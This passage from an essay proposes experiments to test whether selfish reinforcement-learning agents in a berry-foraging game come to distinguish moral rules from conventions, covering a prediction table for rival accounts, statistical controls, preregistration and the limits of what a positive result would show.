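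Modeling a taboo requires something like disgust. Suppose a gray berry is worth the usual 2 points, but eating it is unpleasant enough to take 3 points from the eater. Its net value is then −1, the same as the harmful berry's for an agent with a weight of 0.5. Even a selfish agent will avoid gray berries when there are no enforcers, when the altar permits eating them, and in every group, so it passes both of Turiel's formal criteria when judged by compliance. Only its treatment of others shows that it is selfish, since it has no reason to spend points punishing a neighbor for eating one.

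If the sight of a gray berry is also unpleasant, the taboo can become a harm rule, because seven onlookers who lose a point each lose more in total than the victim of the harmful berry. Royzman and colleagues made this objection to the dinner party. The test should therefore compare gray berries that agents eat in view of others with gray berries that they eat behind a screen.

### What rival accounts predict

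Four accounts of how agents handle rules make different predictions for these tests.

On the harm-based account, learners form a concept of harm because it is useful, and they treat rules against harm alike because those rules all prevent it. A selfish agent could use the concept only to predict punishment, so the first column of predictions assumes that the agent also has some stake in its neighbors' losses.

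On Sripada and Stich's account, an agent has a single motive to obey and enforce any rule it has absorbed. This differs from the rule-respecting agent in the altar test, which drops a rule once the rule is withdrawn at the altar. On the third account, norms are learned equilibria, patterns of behavior that last because no agent gains by being the only one to depart from them. On the last account, each agent does whatever earns it the most reward.

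Kelly and Stich spell out most of the predictions for a single norm capacity, but for people rather than learning agents. The others follow from the definitions. The table assumes that the agents know what has changed and don't otherwise depend on their neighbors' rewards.

| Test | Concept of harm | One capacity for norms | Learned equilibria | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers leave | Keeps only the harm rule | Keeps both rules | Drops both, unless neighbors begin to enforce one | Drops both |
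| Altar permits the act | Keeps only the harm rule | Keeps both | Drops a rule when others stop enforcing it | Drops a rule when punishment stops |
| New group has neither rule | Keeps only the harm rule | Depends on whom each rule covers | Adopts the local pattern | Drops both |
| Harm increases, deterrence matched | Sanctions increase | Depends on what the rule specifies | Depends on the group's practice | Chooses the sanction that pays best |
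| Berry stops harming anyone | Objection weakens | No change | No change until others stop punishing | No change while punishment lasts |
| New harm that nobody punishes | Avoids it | Commits it | Commits it | Commits it |
| Neighbor breaks a taboo in private | Ignores it | Punishes it | Punishes it if the group supports this | Ignores it unless punishing pays |

Removing the enforcers separates the first two accounts from each other and from the last two. If agents keep both rules, they have probably absorbed norms as such. If they keep only the harm rule, their response to the new, unpunished harm shows whether they have a concept that covers unfamiliar cases or have only learned to avoid one harmful berry.

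Learned equilibria and reward maximization are harder to separate because an equilibrium can consist entirely of reward maximizers. They differ in whether the payoffs alone explain the outcome or the group's history is also needed. An experimenter could give two sets of populations identical payoffs, train one to punish eating blue berries and the other to punish eating yellow ones, and then let both keep learning without programmed enforcers. If each set still enforced its own rule much later, the payoffs alone couldn't explain the difference.

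Agents programmed to care about their neighbors would also fit the first column, so the informative populations are again those that begin selfish and depend on one another. To meet the table's assumption, the experimenter has to end that dependence before the tests and let the agents learn that it has ended.

Some agents will fit none of the columns. One that keeps the harm rule even when the altar permits the harm, but drops it among strangers, may care only about its own group. One that condemns breaking a taboo even with permission, but not when it happens abroad, would resemble Nichols's college students. To find out how common such cases are, the experimenter needs more than two rules. With twelve forbidden berries, including the authority-approved harms and the taboos, the experimenter gets a separate set of results for each rule. If the responses cluster, most rules will produce either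 all the moral responses or none, whereas if there is only a general capacity for norms, the responses will occur in many combinations.

### Three controls

The unit of analysis is the population, not the agent, for the reason given earlier. Suppose an experimenter trains 10 populations of 12 agents and the correlation between agents in the same population is 0.8. The 120 agents then carry about as much information as

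120 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.8) ≈ 12

independent ones. The experiment therefore needs a good number of separate training runs, each from its own random starting point. If all of 20 runs show the moral pattern, the true rate of failure could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval).

The selfish control populations provide the baseline, so they should take every test, including the new ones. The result of interest is how much more often the moral pattern appears in the other populations than in the controls.

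The experimenter should also write down the predictions before looking at the results. Seven independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one. The plan should specify which berries count as harmful, how long agents have to adapt, and which combination of results would count as a failure. This keeps the experimenter from changing definitions to fit the results. Turiel's group described its method as moving back and forth between definitions and data, which is reasonable during exploration. But when people gave moral answers about incest without mentioning harm, the group could change what "moral" covered instead of recording a failed prediction.

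### What a full pass would establish

If independent populations that started out selfish passed every test with these controls in place, that would be good evidence that learners can arrive at Turiel's distinction without human language and without a designer who tells them to care.

A pass would also bear on the argument about innateness. The philosopher Susan Dwyer thinks that children's early grasp of the distinction points to something like an inborn moral grammar. Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggest that humans have a built-in prohibition resembling the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that robots must not harm people. If agents passed without such a prohibition, that would show that experience can be enough for some learners, though not that children learn the distinction that way.

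The claim that the distinction is a natural abstraction is stronger still, because it concerns many different learners. Twenty runs of the same network in the same game are not enough to test it, since they differ only in their random starting points. The experimenter would have to vary the type of network, what the agents can see, and the form of the harm, for example by having agents block a neighbor's path or destroy its store of food. The concept should appear in all these versions and be absent where it is useless. If neighbors behaved the same after a loss as before it, and nothing else depended on the loss, a selfish learner would have no use for a concept of harm. Finding the concept there anyway would suggest that some feature of the design, such as the flicker, had produced it.

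Even in the best case, the result would apply only to concepts that arise in worlds somewhat like the berry game. Harm is unusually easy to notice in a world where every loss is visible and has a clear cause, whereas much human harm is delayed, indirect or disputed.

Turiel's criteria are meant to identify which judgments are moral, and a moral judgment can be mistaken, so none of these results could show that harming others is wrong. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two meanings of "moral," one opposed to "nonmoral" and the other to "immoral," and Turiel's criteria concern the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes writers in this tradition for sometimes treating evidence that a judgment is moral as evidence that it is true.

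An agent with a weight of −0.5 gains from its neighbors' losses, so the harmful berry is worth 2 + 3 = 5 points to it and the harmless one 2. It would seek out harm in any group, with or without the altar's permission, and would stop preferring the harmful berry if it stopped hurting anyone. It could have exactly the same concept of harm as an agent that avoids hurting its neighbors, and both could have learned the concept because it helps predict what happens. But its usefulness for prediction doesn't give either agent a reason to spare them.
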